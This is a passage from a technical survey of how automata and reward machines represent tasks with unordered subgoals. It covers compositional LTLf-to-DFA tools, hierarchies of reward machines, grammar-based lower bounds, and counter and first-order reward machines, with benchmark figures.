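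*Compositional Approach to Translate LTLf/LDLf into Deterministic Finite Automata* (De Giacomo and Favorito, 2021) describes Lydia, which splits the formula further, down to its smallest parts, and minimises after every step. It uses a product for each "and" and other automaton operations for the temporal operators. With a limit of 300 seconds per formula, Lydia was often faster than LISA, and on one Nim formula it took 35 seconds where LISA took 109. But Lydia always lists its states, and it ran out of memory on the largest counters, which LISA could still handle.

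*DAG-Based Compositional Approaches for LTLf to DFA Conversions*, by Bansal, Kankariya and Li, describes a later tool, LISA2, that splits formulas only at "and" and "or" signs outside the temporal operators. LISA2 also merges repeated subformulas and translates each one once, which produces a directed acyclic graph (DAG) instead of a tree. Where several parts share a subformula, it may factor it out, rewriting (ψ ∨ φ1) ∧ (ψ ∨ φ2) as ψ ∨ (φ1 ∧ φ2). The tools were tested on 490 formulas from a 2023 synthesis competition, with four hours for each. Of the 90 non-random formulas, LISA2 solved about 50% more than earlier tools did. One Nim formula took Lydia 53 minutes and LISA2 0.42 seconds.

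These savings depend on repetition. The counter formulas contained few repeated parts, and merging and rewriting barely reduced the number of steps. The goals F p1, F p2 and F p3 also differ, although they have the same shape. Bansal, Kankariya and Li suggest reusing work between subformulas that differ only in their proposition names, so a program could build one reach automaton and copy it. But LISA2 outputs a minimal DFA with every state listed, so the final DFA for n reach goals would still have 2^n states.

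### Compact transitions with explicit states

Spot, a software library for temporal logic and automata, addresses growth in the number of labels rather than states. Ten propositions give 1,024 possible labels, so the flat automaton for ten items has 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 pairs of state and label. *Engineering an LTLf Synthesis Tool* (Duret-Lutz, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the number of labels is always exponential in the number of propositions, whereas the double-exponential growth in states occurs only in the worst case. Spot stores each state's transitions as a multi-terminal BDD (MTBDD), whose terminals represent next states instead of "true" and "false".

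The direct translation labels each state with the formula that remains to be satisfied. The diagram for F p1 tests only p1. If p1 is true, nothing remains and the trace may end there. Otherwise F p1 remains. To translate F p1 ∧ F p2, the program combines the two diagrams and takes the conjunction of the formulas at their ends. This gives four possible results, one for each set of subgoals that may remain: F p1 ∧ F p2, F p1 alone, F p2 alone, or nothing.

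Different states can share parts of their diagrams. For n reach goals, sharing leaves n × 2^(n−1) test nodes, or 5,120 for ten goals, far fewer than the million pairs of state and label. The growth is still exponential because each set of unfinished goals remains a separate state. According to the documentation for Spot's *ltlf2dfa* translator, each node takes 16 bytes and each state takes 4, so the automaton needs about 189 megabytes for twenty goals and about 280 gigabytes for thirty. The fully symbolic version for thirty goals has 122 nodes.

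The translator can also build the automaton from parts, and according to the manual page for Spot's *LTLF2DFA*, it does this and minimises by default. Spot's synthesis tool, ltlfsynt, instead translates the formula directly and solves the game as it builds the automaton, so it can stop once the winner is determined. Duret-Lutz, Zhu and colleagues compared ltlfsynt with seven other tools on 1,397 competition specifications. Each tool had 15 minutes and 4 GB of memory to decide whether a suitable controller exists. The table shows how many specifications ltlfsynt's best configuration and three of the other tools solved. Nike, like ltlfsynt, builds the automaton during the search. LISA2 was not in the comparison.

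| Tool | Games (120) | Patterns (40) | Random (1,237) | Total (1,397) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ltlfsynt | 99 | 40 | 1,235 | 1,374 |
| Nike | 20 | 40 | 1,176 | 1,236 |
| LISA | 34 | 37 | 1,137 | 1,208 |
| Lydia | 35 | 38 | 1,069 | 1,142 |

Part of ltlfsynt's lead comes from simplifying specifications before it starts. With that step turned off, it still solved 1,287.

The "patterns" include conjunctions of reach and avoid goals, but they do not directly test the collection task, because each variable occurs only once and simple checks settle the answer without building the automaton. For example, a controller that can set p1 to p10 freely satisfies all ten reach goals by making every proposition true at the first step, whereas a robot on a grid has to travel between the items. The benchmark therefore shows that ltlfsynt is fast in general, but not how well it handles unordered subgoals.

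Several recent tools combine small automata only while they solve the game. The tool in *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (2025) translates each finite-trace part of a specification into its own DFA and forms the product symbolically during the search. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) also forms the product during the search, for sets of specifications that a controller may be unable to satisfy together. Its experiments suggest that working with subsets of the specifications makes the symbolic games much smaller.

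Other work from 2026 extends the MTBDD approach. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* adapts ltlfsynt to controllers that cannot observe every input. In their paper on obligations, Duret-Lutz and colleagues solve games over infinite traces directly on the diagrams and report shorter running times than Spot's previous method on 108 competition specifications. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* breaks general LTL formulas into finite-trace parts, which lets the software minimise every intermediate DFA.

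### Pure-past formulas

Pure-past LTL formulas translate directly into state bits. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024) note in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* that a program can turn such a formula into a symbolic DFA in linear time.

The operator "once p" is true if p is true now or was true at some earlier position. A program can evaluate it from the current label and the previous value of "once p", using the rule x′ = x ∨ p, the same as for a reach goal. The operator "φ since ψ" means that ψ was true at some point and φ has been true at every position after that. It is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and "φ since ψ" was true one step earlier, so it also needs only one bit. The remaining temporal operator, "yesterday φ", needs one bit to store the previous value of φ.

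A pure-past formula with m temporal operators therefore needs about m bits, so its DFA grows no faster than a single exponential. Future formulas generally cannot be tracked this way, because the value of "eventually p" at one position depends on labels the program has not yet read. Reach goals are an easy case because F p at the start of a trace is equivalent to "once p" at the end.

Aminof and colleagues cite results showing that translating a formula from LTLf to pure-past form, or the reverse, can make it exponentially longer. For the collection task, however, a user can write the short pure-past version from the start.

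### Separate rewards for separate subgoals

The reward machine for the three-item task gives a reward only when the robot has all three items. A user might instead want to give a reward of 1 the first time the robot collects each item. With n items, a flat machine needs 2^n states to do this, for the same reason as the machine that penalizes each broken rule once. The user can also write n two-state reward machines, one for each item.

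Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, define this arrangement for any number of reward machines. At each step, the agent chooses one action based on the environment state s and the vector of machine states (u_1, …, u_m). Every machine then reads the resulting label, moves to its next state and outputs a reward. The agent receives the weighted sum

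R = w_1 r_1 + … + w_m r_m,

where r_i is the reward from machine i and w_i is its weight.

Since the rewards add up, it is tempting to train a separate policy for each machine and add up the results. This works for evaluating a fixed policy π. If V_i(π) is the expected discounted reward from machine i under π, the total value of π is the weighted sum of the V_i(π). It does not generally work for finding the best policy. With weights of 1,

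max over π of [V_1(π) + … + V_m(π)] ≤ max over π of V_1(π) + … + max over π of V_m(π).

The right-hand side lets each machine have its own best policy, but the robot can follow only one. The two sides are equal only if a single policy is best for every machine.

Suppose three corridors meet at a junction, with a wall on the fourth side. Each corridor has one item at its dead end, two moves from the junction. The robot starts at the junction and stays in place if it walks into the wall. Each item gives a reward of 1, and rewards lose 10% of their value with each move, so a reward on move k is worth 0.9^(k−1).

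The best policy for any single item collects it on the second move and earns 0.9, so the three separate optima add up to 2.7. The robot can actually collect the items on moves 2, 6 and 10, which earns 0.9 + 0.59 + 0.387, or about 1.88.

The sum is also highest for the wrong action. Each item's value for an action is what the item is worth if the robot takes that action and then goes straight for the item. Entering a corridor keeps the value of its item at 0.9, but the other two items now each take four moves to reach, counting this one, and are worth 0.729 each, for a sum of 2.358. Walking into the wall delays all three items by one move, which makes them worth 0.81 each, for a sum of 2.43. A robot that maximizes the sum therefore walks into the wall, faces the same choice again, and never collects anything.

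The machines can stay separate in memory, but the agent has to judge each action by its effect on all of them together. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues therefore use one value function over the environment state and the full vector of machine states. Other researchers train a policy that takes a set of DFAs as input.

The situation changes if three robots each handle one item and can move without affecting the others. Corazza, Partovi Aria and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information*, study when a team can divide a task in this way. They start from a reward machine for the whole team and derive a local machine for each agent by merging the states that the agent cannot distinguish using the events it observes. They then recombine the local machines by parallel composition, which is the product construction applied to reward machines.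 The combined machine reaches a terminal state only when every local machine has reached one. The division passes their strict test if the combined machine behaves the same as the original.

The three-item cube can be decomposed into three local machines. A robot that observes only p1 cannot distinguish between states that differ only in items 2 and 3, so its local machine has two states. Composing the three local machines in parallel gives the cube again.

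Corazza and colleagues describe another task for which the division fails. One agent must close a leaking pipe and unlock a door, and a second agent must go through the door and start a generator. Starting the generator before the first agent has closed the pipe ruins the task. The second agent observes the door but not the pipe, so the local machines cannot enforce this order. Corazza and colleagues' relaxed test can accept such a division given extra knowledge about the order of events, for example, that the first agent always closes the pipe before it unlocks the door.

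### Planning over the combinations

The main objection to factored automata is that a small description does not reduce the number of situations the agent may face. Twenty bits can record which of twenty items a robot has collected, but those bits have 1,048,576 possible combinations. On a grid of 100 cells, the robot's position and progress together have over 100 million combinations. Tabular Q-learning needs separate estimates for each one, however compactly the program stores the automaton.

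Synthesis has a similar problem. A program can solve the game on the DFA by starting with the accepting states and repeatedly adding every state from which the controller can force the game into the current set. According to *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* (2024), solving the game takes time proportional to the number of states in the DFA. That number is 2^n for n reach goals, and for LTLf formulas in general it can be doubly exponential in formula length.

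Bansal and colleagues tested a tool, Part, that solves the game on the separate symbolic DFAs without building their product. The state explosion reappeared while Part was computing the winning states. Even with LISA's smaller automata, computing the winning states could take more than 90% of the total time on counter formulas, because the number of rounds was exponential in the number of bits.

Defenders of factored automata can reply that storage and specification are worth improving on their own. A user can add or remove a subgoal by changing only one small machine. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues also argue that translating a temporal formula into a single reward machine typically produces a large automaton that obscures the original task.

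Compact storage can also speed up planning if the sets of states the planner needs have a regular structure. If a robot could pick up any one missing item at each step without travelling, it could finish a twenty-item task within ten steps from any of the 616,666 states with at most ten items missing. A BDD can describe this set with at most 220 test nodes, because only the number of missing items, up to ten, has to be tracked. On a real grid, the number of moves needed depends on where the robot is and which items are missing, so the sets may be much less regular and their diagrams much larger.

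A planner can also avoid building combinations it never needs. On one large Nim game, ltlfsynt ran out of time when it built the whole automaton first, but finished in about seven minutes when it solved the game while building the automaton. But over all 1,397 specifications, the same change raised the number solved only from 1,360 to 1,364.

In reinforcement learning, a neural network can take the n bits as separate inputs instead of learning an unrelated estimate for each of the 2^n states. What it learns about reaching item 3 when item 1 is missing may then carry over to cases where item 1 is done. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues include the machine states in the network's observation and call this a more compact way to represent values. They leave to future work a comparison with methods that learn separate values for each machine state, so their experiments do not measure how much training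 this saves.

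## The view that large tasks should be built from machines that call each other

In *Hierarchies of Reward Machines*, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2023) let one task automaton call another, wait for it to finish and then continue, as procedures do in a program. A hierarchy of reward machines can be exponentially smaller than the flat automaton for the same task, and their software learned hierarchies for tasks on which learners of flat machines failed. But the saving depends on calling the same machine many times, and unordered subgoals offer few chances to do this.

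### Calls, contexts and the call stack

Every transition in a hierarchy specifies a machine to call and a condition, known as the context, on the current label. When a call begins, the program puts the calling machine and the state in which it should resume on a call stack. The called machine then reads the labels. Once it reaches an accepting state, the program takes the caller off the stack and moves it to its next state. An ordinary transition, such as "on event p1, go to state 2", counts as a call to a trivial "leaf" machine that returns immediately.

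A call begins only if the current label satisfies the context and triggers a first move in the called machine. Otherwise the caller stays where it is. The context applies only to that first label. Its main purpose is to keep the hierarchy deterministic when one label could start two different calls.

No machine may call itself, either directly or through other machines. Because recursion is banned, each machine has a height, which is the largest number of nested calls from it to the leaf. The leaf has height 0, a machine that calls only the leaf has height 1, and a machine that calls those has height 2. The root machine, at the top, determines the reward. If any machine enters a rejecting state, the whole task fails.

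Furelos-Blanco and colleagues illustrate this with BOOK, a task on a grid based on Minecraft. The agent must make paper and leather, in either order, and then visit a final location. Making paper requires two events in order, written here as a and w. Making leather requires c and then w. Visiting the final location produces t.

The PAPER and LEATHER machines have three states each: start, halfway and finished. The BOOK machine has five: nothing made, paper made, leather made, both made, and book finished. From "nothing made", it can call PAPER in the context "not c" or LEATHER with no restriction. If a and c occur in the same label, the context blocks PAPER and only LEATHER starts.

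| Label | Active machine and its state | Call stack |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | BOOK, nothing made | empty |
| {a} | PAPER, halfway | BOOK, to resume at "paper made" |
| {} | PAPER, halfway | BOOK, to resume at "paper made" |
| {w} | BOOK, paper made | empty |
| {c} | LEATHER, halfway | BOOK, to resume at "both made" |
| {w} | BOOK, both made | empty |
| {t} | BOOK, book finished | empty |

Events determine which call begins, regardless of the agent's plan. If the agent sets out to make paper but steps on c first, LEATHER starts and the agent has to change its plan. Once a call has begun, events that do not advance the active machine have no effect. An agent that triggers a, then c, then w has made paper, but its visit to c does not count towards leather because PAPER was active.

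### Flattening a hierarchy

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that every hierarchy has an equivalent flat machine, meaning one that accepts the same traces and rejects the same traces. The ban on recursion makes this possible by limiting the depth of the call stack, which leaves only finitely many combinations of active machine, state and stack.

Their construction replaces each call with a copy of the called machine. Suppose a caller moves from state u to state v by calling machine M. The flat machine keeps u and v, which serve as M's start and accepting states, and adds a new copy of each of M's other states. The context becomes an extra condition on the first transitions of the copy. If M can return to its start state, the construction first adds a second version of that state, so that the context applies only when the call begins. The algorithm works from the lowest machines up to the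 root.

For BOOK, the root has five states and makes four calls to PAPER or LEATHER. Flattening the hierarchy adds one halfway state per call, for a total of nine. Two of those states can merge because each can only move to "both made", on w, so the flat machine needs eight. The hierarchy has 5 + 3 + 3 = 11 states, not counting the leaf, so it is larger here.

The second theorem states that an equivalent flat machine can have exponentially more states and transitions than the hierarchy, relative to the root's height. The proof uses a hierarchy with one machine at each height. The lowest requires a and then b. Every other machine has three states and calls the machine below it twice in a row. If the root has height h, the hierarchy has 3h states. The flat version doubles in length at each level:

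- at height 1, it has 3 states;
- at height 2, it has 3 + 2 × (3 − 2) = 5;
- at height 3, it has 3 + 2 × (5 − 2) = 9;
- at height h, it has 2^h + 1.

A hierarchy of height 10 has 30 states, and its flat equivalent has 1,025. No two states in the flat machine can merge, because each stands for a different number of remaining steps. The task's 1,024 events alternate between a and b in a completely fixed order, so the flat machine is a single chain. The hierarchy is small because it describes this long repetition by repeated doubling.

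Without reuse, the hierarchy no longer saves states. If each machine in the example called the one below it only once, the hierarchy would have 2h states and the flat machine only two. More generally, suppose each machine has one accepting state and no rejecting states, and exactly one call leads to each machine except the root. Flattening then removes two states for each call and copies nothing twice, so the flat machine is no larger than the hierarchy, apart from any extra start states. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues give the rule of thumb that a level of the hierarchy is useful when the machines on it make more calls than there are machines on the level below.

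### Learning hierarchies from traces

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also present LHRM, a method that learns a hierarchy for each of several related tasks while the agent learns to carry them out. It starts with tasks of height 1 and moves up a level once the agent performs well enough on the current ones. The user must supply the tasks, their heights and the set of possible events.

For each new task, LHRM collects successful traces and passes the ten shortest to ILASP, a program that learns logical rules from examples. ILASP searches for a root machine that classifies the traces correctly and may call any machine from a lower level. If a later trace contradicts the learned machine, ILASP searches again. The search adds a state only when no machine of the current size fits, which keeps the root as small as possible for a given limit on the complexity of its transition formulas.

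The experiments used thirteen crafting tasks on grids and nine tasks in WATERWORLD, a two-dimensional box in which the agent must touch moving coloured balls in a required order. Each experiment had five runs, with ten random layouts per run and two hours for learning the machines. On an open 7 × 7 grid, LHRM took an average of 1,010 seconds to learn the machines for all thirteen crafting tasks. In WATERWORLD without hazards, it took 35 seconds.

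Furelos-Blanco and colleagues then compared LHRM with methods that learn one flat machine. The table shows average learning times for MILKBUCKET, a short task in which the agent makes a bucket and then triggers one more event.

| Method | What it learns | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| LHRM | hierarchy | 1.5 |
| LHRM | flat machine | 3.2 |
| JIRP | flat machine | 17.1 |
| DeepSynth | flat machine | 325.6 |
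| LRM | flat machine | 347.5 |

The 1.5 seconds do not include learning the BUCKET machine, which took another 0.9 seconds. The total of 2.4 seconds is still less than 3.2 seconds, but the gap is small. DeepSynth and LRM take much longer, largely because they instead look for a machine that predicts the next label well, and on this grid almost any event can come next. DeepSynth's machines had about 13 states and 93 transitions on average, whereas the smallest correct machine has four states and three transitions.

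The differences were larger on harder tasks. LHRM learned the root machines for BOOK, BOOKQUILL (a book and a quill, in either order) and CAKE within a few minutes each, while learning an informative flat machine was infeasible. In WATERWORLD, one task requires red then green and also blue then cyan, with the two pairs in either order. LHRM learned the task's root machine in 4.5 seconds, while the flat learners ran out of time.

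The flat machine for BOOK needs only eight states, so exponential state growth did not cause these failures. Finding even an eight-state machine that fits a set of traces is already hard. *FORM* (2025), a paper on reward machines that use first-order logic, warns that learning quickly becomes infeasible as the number of states, events or alternative conditions on a transition increases. A hierarchy helps by splitting one hard search into several easier ones. None of the tasks has more than two unordered parts at any one level, so the experiments do not show how well the method works with more.

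Each machine LHRM learns also slows later searches, because ILASP has to consider it as a possible call. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues measured this by repeating the experiments with only the necessary machines available. The table gives average times for learning the root machine on the open grid.

| Task | All lower machines callable (seconds) | Only the necessary ones (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
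| BOOK | 191.2 | 45.8 |
| MAP | 549.4 | 64.1 |
| BOOKQUILL | 17.9 | 4.5 |
| CAKE | 74.5 | 9.1 |

Overall, the restriction made learning five to seven times faster on the crafting tasks and 1.5 times faster in WATERWORLD. But to get this speedup, a user has to know in advance which machines a new task needs. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues leave automatic selection of the machines to future work.

Hierarchies also help the agent explore. On a grid with four rooms and lava, an agent that chose individual moves at random needed 128 times as many episodes to collect successful MILKBUCKET traces as one that tried policies it had learned for simpler tasks.

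When people wrote the machines by hand, the agent could treat each call as a separate learning problem, though separately trained policies may not combine into the best policy for the whole task. On the same grid, agents learned BOOKQUILL and CAKE faster with the hierarchy than with the smallest flat machine, but learned MILKBUCKET at similar speeds with both. The hierarchy also had little advantage when the grid was small, which made rewards easier to find, or when no choice of subtask could make the agent fail.

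### Later extensions

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Hierarchy of Reward Machines* (2024) adapts the idea to teams of agents. It arranges events in levels, with directly observable events at the bottom, and gives each higher-level event its own reward machine. That machine takes the relevant lower-level events as input and gives a reward of 1 when its subtask is complete. If a subtask requires n lower-level events in any order, its machine still needs a separate state for each of the 2^n subsets of events that may have occurred.

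*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack of unlimited depth to a single reward machine. The machine can then specify tasks that no finite automaton can, such as finding treasure in a maze of any size and returning by the same route. It pushes each move onto the stack on the way in and removes them one at a time on the way out.

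An agent's policy can become very large if it depends on the whole stack. After 20 moves in four directions, it may have to distinguish about 1.5 trillion possible stacks. In the maze, however, the best move depends only on the top symbol, so the policy has five cases, one for each direction and one for an empty stack. Varricchione and colleagues give a procedure for checking whether the top k symbols are enough for a given task.

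### Unordered calls

Suppose a root machine calls n other machines, one for each subgoal, and they can run in any order. Between calls the stack is empty, so only the root's own state can record which machines have finished. The root therefore needs 2^n states, by the same argument as for a flat automaton. For example, the first four states of the BOOK machine correspond to the four subsets of {paper, leather}.

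A cleverer hierarchy might move some of this record-keeping into the machines it calls. For example, each agenda could have its own machine, which waits for any remaining item and then calls the machine for the agenda without that item. Each machine would be simple, but there would be one for almost every subset of the items. A result about grammars shows that no other arrangement avoids exponential growth either.

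### A lower bound from grammars

A context-free grammar generates strings by replacing variables according to fixed rules. The orders of events in BOOK, for example, follow from these rules:

- BOOK → PAPER LEATHER t
- BOOK → LEATHER PAPER t
- PAPER → a w
- LEATHER → c w

A variable in a grammar rule works much like a call to a machine. In *Regular Expressions*, Ellul, Krawetz and colleagues (2005) proved that every context-free grammar for the set of all permutations of n symbols has exponential size. In *Lower bounds for context-free grammars*, Filmus (2011) extended the result to many other languages, including the set of strings that contain every symbol at least once. If each label contains one event, that set is exactly the collection task. Filmus's lower bound on grammar size grows like 1.37^n / n^(3/4).

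The proof starts with grammars in which each rule replaces a variable with two variables or one symbol. In the derivation of any permutation, some variable must produce a block containing at least a third but less than two thirds of the symbols. If the same variable produces block x in one permutation and block y in another, the grammar also generates the strings with x and y swapped. Those strings contain every symbol only if x and y consist of the same symbols, so all blocks of this size that a variable produces must use the same set of symbols. Only a small share of the permutations contain a block made from any given set, so the grammar needs many variables, at least 42 for 12 symbols and more than a million for 30. The bound for general grammars is weaker because converting a grammar to this restricted form can roughly square its size.

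Both papers predate reward machines, so neither states the following consequence for hierarchies, which we derive from their results. Suppose a hierarchy with N states in total accepts exactly the traces in which all n events occur. It must also work when every label contains exactly one event, so we can restrict it to those traces and translate it into a grammar.

For each state u, let V_u be a variable that generates every sequence of events leading from u to an accepting state of the same machine. For each event e, let V_(u,e) generate those sequences that begin with e and in which e triggers a transition immediately. The rules are as follows:

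- If u is accepting, V_u can become the empty string. In the root, it can also become e V_u for any event e, since later events do not undo success.
- If e has no effect in u, V_u can become e V_u.
- If e triggers a transition from u, V_u can become V_(u,e).
- If that transition is an ordinary one to v, V_(u,e) becomes e V_v.
- If it calls a machine with start state s and resumes at v, V_(u,e) becomes V_(s,e) V_v.

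The last rule passes e to the called machine, so the grammar can check the context of every nested call against the same first event. Because the hierarchy is deterministic, each pair of u and e has at most one transition, so the grammar has about 2nN rules, each with at most two symbols on the right. A hierarchy of polynomial size would produce a grammar of polynomial size, which Filmus's theorem rules out. N must grow at least as fast as 1.37^n / n^(7/4), up to a constant factor.

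This rules out any hierarchy whose size grows only polynomially with n, though one with fewer than 2^n states may still exist. The derivation doesn't rely on the ban on recursion, so the same holds if machines can call themselves. *Compressing Permutation Groups into Grammars and Polytopes. A Graph Embedding Approach* (2020) notes that grammar size and pushdown-automaton size are polynomially related, so pushdown reward machines have the same limitation.

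Calls are the obstacle because every machine below the running one on the stack stays fixed. Twelve separate two-state automata can track twelve items with 24 states in total because they all run at once. More powerful grammars can also avoid the growth. Fortnow and Gasarch (2015) note that a context-sensitive grammar, whose rules can depend on neighbouring symbols, generates all permutations with a size proportional to n^2.

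### Grouping the subgoals

A user can still get a small hierarchy by restricting the order. Suppose there are 12 items in three groups of four, and the robot must finish each group before starting another. It can choose the order of the groups and of the items within each group.

The root has 8 states, one for each set of finished groups. Each group has a machine with 16 subset states, so the hierarchy has 8 + 3 × 16 = 56 states. The root calls each group's machine from four states, one for each set of other groups that may already be finished, which makes 12 calls. Flattening adds 14 states per call, for a total of 8 + 12 × 14 = 176. If the robot could collect the items in any order, the smallest DFA would have 2^12 = 4,096 states.

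The restriction on order accounts for most of the saving. The 176 flat states correspond to the subsets in which at most one group is partly complete, and the restriction rules out the other 3,920. Calls then reduce the 176 states to 56 by reusing each group machine four times.

Fewer traces satisfy the restricted task. Suppose the groups are items 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12, and the robot collects item 1, then item 5, then all the others in numerical order. It ends up with all 12 items, which satisfies the original formula, but the hierarchy rejects the trace. Item 5 did not count because the first group's machine was active when the robot picked it up. The second group's machine is therefore still active at the end, so items 9 to 12 did not count either. The hierarchy accepts 82,944 of the 479,001,600 orders in which the robot could collect each item once, or one in 5,775.

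Other ways of dividing the 12 items give different sizes.

| Groups | States in the hierarchy | States when flattened | Accepted orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 group of 12 | 4,098 | 4,096 | 479,001,600 |
| 2 groups of 6 | 132 | 252 | 1,036,800 |
| 3 groups of 4 | 56 | 176 | 82,944 |
| 4 groups of 3 | 48 | 208 | 31,104 |
| 6 groups of 2 | 88 | 448 | 46,080 |
| 12 groups of 1 | 4,120 | 4,096 | 479,001,600 |

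In the first and last rows, which allow every order, the hierarchy is slightly larger than the flat automaton. With more levels, the number of states can grow linearly with the number of items. Sixteen items can be divided into two halves, each half into two quarters, and so on down to single items. This takes 15 machines with four states each, or 60 states, compared with 65,536 for the unrestricted task. But the hierarchy accepts only 32,768 of the roughly 21 trillion possible orders.

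How much the restriction lengthens the robot's route depends on where the items are. If each group of four occupies its own room, finishing one room before entering the next is probably a sensible route anyway. If there are four rooms and each contains one item from every group, an unrestricted robot can empty each room in a single visit, while a robot following the grouped task has to go round the rooms three times.

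## The view that the machine's state should record something other than a subset

Several researchers have proposed reward machines whose states record less than the set of completed subgoals, such as the number of subgoals left, or list the remaining subgoals in a way that lets the agent reuse what it has learned. Some of these machines have only one state for the unfinished task, however many unordered items there are. The 2^n lower bound still holds for every machine that reads only the events p1 to pn, so these small machines need another part of the system to record which items the robot has collected.

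### Counters

In *Numeric Reward Machines*, Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2024) let a reward machine read numbers as well as true-or-false events. The number they use is the distance to the next target in an ordered task. In one version, the robot earns a small reward r whenever it gets closer to a target and a larger reward R when it arrives. If two targets lie in opposite corners and either will do, every step brings the robot closer to one of them, so it could pace back and forth and keep earning r. They calculate that pacing is not worthwhile if r < R(1 − γ), where each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, r must be below 0.1. They left unordered tasks to future work.

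In their 2025 paper, Levina and colleagues addressed unordered tasks using a count of the boxes still on the grid. At each step, the machine reads one of three values instead of the count itself: "went down" if the count fell but is still above zero, "none left" if it is zero, and "unchanged" otherwise.

Their robot can carry only one box at a time and must bring each one to a station. The machine has two working states, fetching and carrying. Picking up any box takes it from fetching to carrying. Reaching the station takes it back to fetching if boxes remain, and otherwise ends the task with a reward of 1. These two states are enough for any number of boxes. If the robot only had to collect the boxes, one working state would be enough, with a loop that continues until "none left" is true.

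This does not contradict the lower bound, because that proof relies on labels that name the items. Once "went down" replaces p1, p2 and p3, picking up item 1 and picking up item 2 produce the same label. Something else must then ensure that each item lowers the count only once. In the box task the environment does this, because a box disappears when the robot takes it. In the three-item task the item cells never run out, so a second visit to item 2 must not change the count, but neither the cell nor the count shows that the visit is a repeat.

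The robot's best next move also depends on which items remain. A robot that observes only its own cell and the number of items left can still collect them in a fixed order, such as item 1 when three remain, item 2 when two remain and item 3 when one remains. But if it departs from that order while exploring, any of the three items could be the last one left. The best action can then differ for the same cell and count, so the pair is not a proper state of an MDP. With ten items, a count of five could correspond to any of 252 sets of remaining items.

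The count is therefore enough only if the environment state itself shows which boxes remain. *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning* (Illanes, Yan and colleagues, 2020) describes such an environment. Its office robot's state includes the robot's position and nine yes-or-no facts: whether it is carrying coffee or mail, whether it has delivered each, and whether it has visited the office and each of four named locations. A user can then define "visit all four locations" as a condition on the current state, and a machine with one working state can reward it. However, the nine facts give each grid cell up to 2^9 = 512 versions, although some combinations cannot occur.

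Levina and colleagues do not train the agent on the numeric machine. They say that a single state covers many stages of the task, so the agent would keep overwriting what it had learned there, and that the machine provides no guidance between the start and the end. Their software unfolds the numeric machine into an ordinary one before learning begins, and the ordinary machine's size is exponential in the number of boxes. The numeric machine saves the user work but does not reduce the number of states the learner has to handle.

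Counters can also stay in use during learning. In *Counting Reward Automata*, Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023) add counters that a machine can raise, lower and test for zero. In one task, a robot collects a random amount of mail, makes one coffee for each recipient and delivers everything. Their automaton needs three working states and two counters, however much mail there is. An ordinary reward machine needs a separate state for every combination of stage and counter values.

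The learner must still handle those combinations, because its state consists of the environment state, the machine state and the value of every counter. If an episode lasts at most 100 steps and each counter can rise by one per step, two counters have up to about 10,000 combinations. In their work on pushdown reward machines, Varricchione and colleagues warn that this growth can severely slow training.

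Counters suit interchangeable items. If a robot needs any ten cups from one coffee machine, even the flat automaton has only 11 states, and a counter reduces them to one working state. Ten distinct items would need one counter each, set to 0 or 1, and the learner would again face 1,024 combinations.

### Quantifiers

First-order logic can refer to all objects of a kind without listing them. In *FORM*, Ardon, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues use it to label the transitions of a reward machine. In their example, an agent on a grid with coloured, numbered checkpoints must visit every yellow checkpoint and then a goal cell. One transition has the condition "for all X, yellow(X)", and the next has the condition "goal". The machine has three states for any number n of yellow checkpoints, whereas the flat automaton has 2^n + 1.

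To evaluate a "for all" condition, the machine keeps a buffer of everything the agent has observed since the machine entered its current state. Once the buffer contains every yellow checkpoint, the transition fires and the machine empties the buffer. Conditions about a single object, or about "some" object of a colour, use only the latest observation.

The buffer is part of the task's memory, so an agent that sees only its surroundings and the machine state cannot tell which checkpoints are left. Ardon and colleagues therefore add one bit per checkpoint to the agent's input, set to 1 if that checkpoint is in the buffer. A factored automaton uses the same n bits, so both have 2^n combinations.

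The method also learns the machine from traces. As with hierarchies, ILASP searches for a small machine that fits the traces, and it searches again when a new trace is a counterexample, meaning a successful trace that the machine does not accept or an unfinished trace that it does. The first search begins once the agent has completed the task by acting at random. The first machine is usually too simple, perhaps with a single transition to acceptance when the agent reaches the goal cell. If the search space contains a correct machine, the process ends with one after finitely many counterexamples.

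Quantifiers speed up the search by reducing the number of states, because the number of possible transitions grows with the square of the number of states. For two yellow checkpoints, a machine without quantifiers has six states, counting one for failure, and 20 possible transitions. The first-order machine has four states and six possible transitions. The table gives the time ILASP took for the final search in three tasks, with a one-hour limit.

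| Task | Without quantifiers | With quantifiers |
|---|---|---|
| All yellow checkpoints, then the goal | 16.3 s | 1.0 s |
| Any green checkpoint except number 12, then the goal, avoiding lava | 0.6 s | 0.5 s |
| Any blue checkpoint, all yellow ones, number 7, then the goal | timed out | 12.8 s |

The second task does not require "all", so both machines have the same number of states and the times are close. In the third, the machine without quantifiers needs only two more states and twice as many transitions, yet ILASP could not find it. Each of these tests had only two yellow checkpoints, and so four subsets. As with BOOK in the hierarchy experiments, exponential growth did not cause the failure.

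In a second experiment, Ardon and colleagues varied n. They trained a separate neural network for each machine state, then reused the machine learned with two yellow checkpoints on grids with four and six, without needing to change it. When they retrained only the network for "visit all yellow", starting from its old weights, the agent learned much faster than from scratch. Retraining every network gave a marginal gain with six checkpoints. A single network shared by all machine states did not transfer successfully. Six checkpoints make 64 combinations of bits, still a small number for a neural network.

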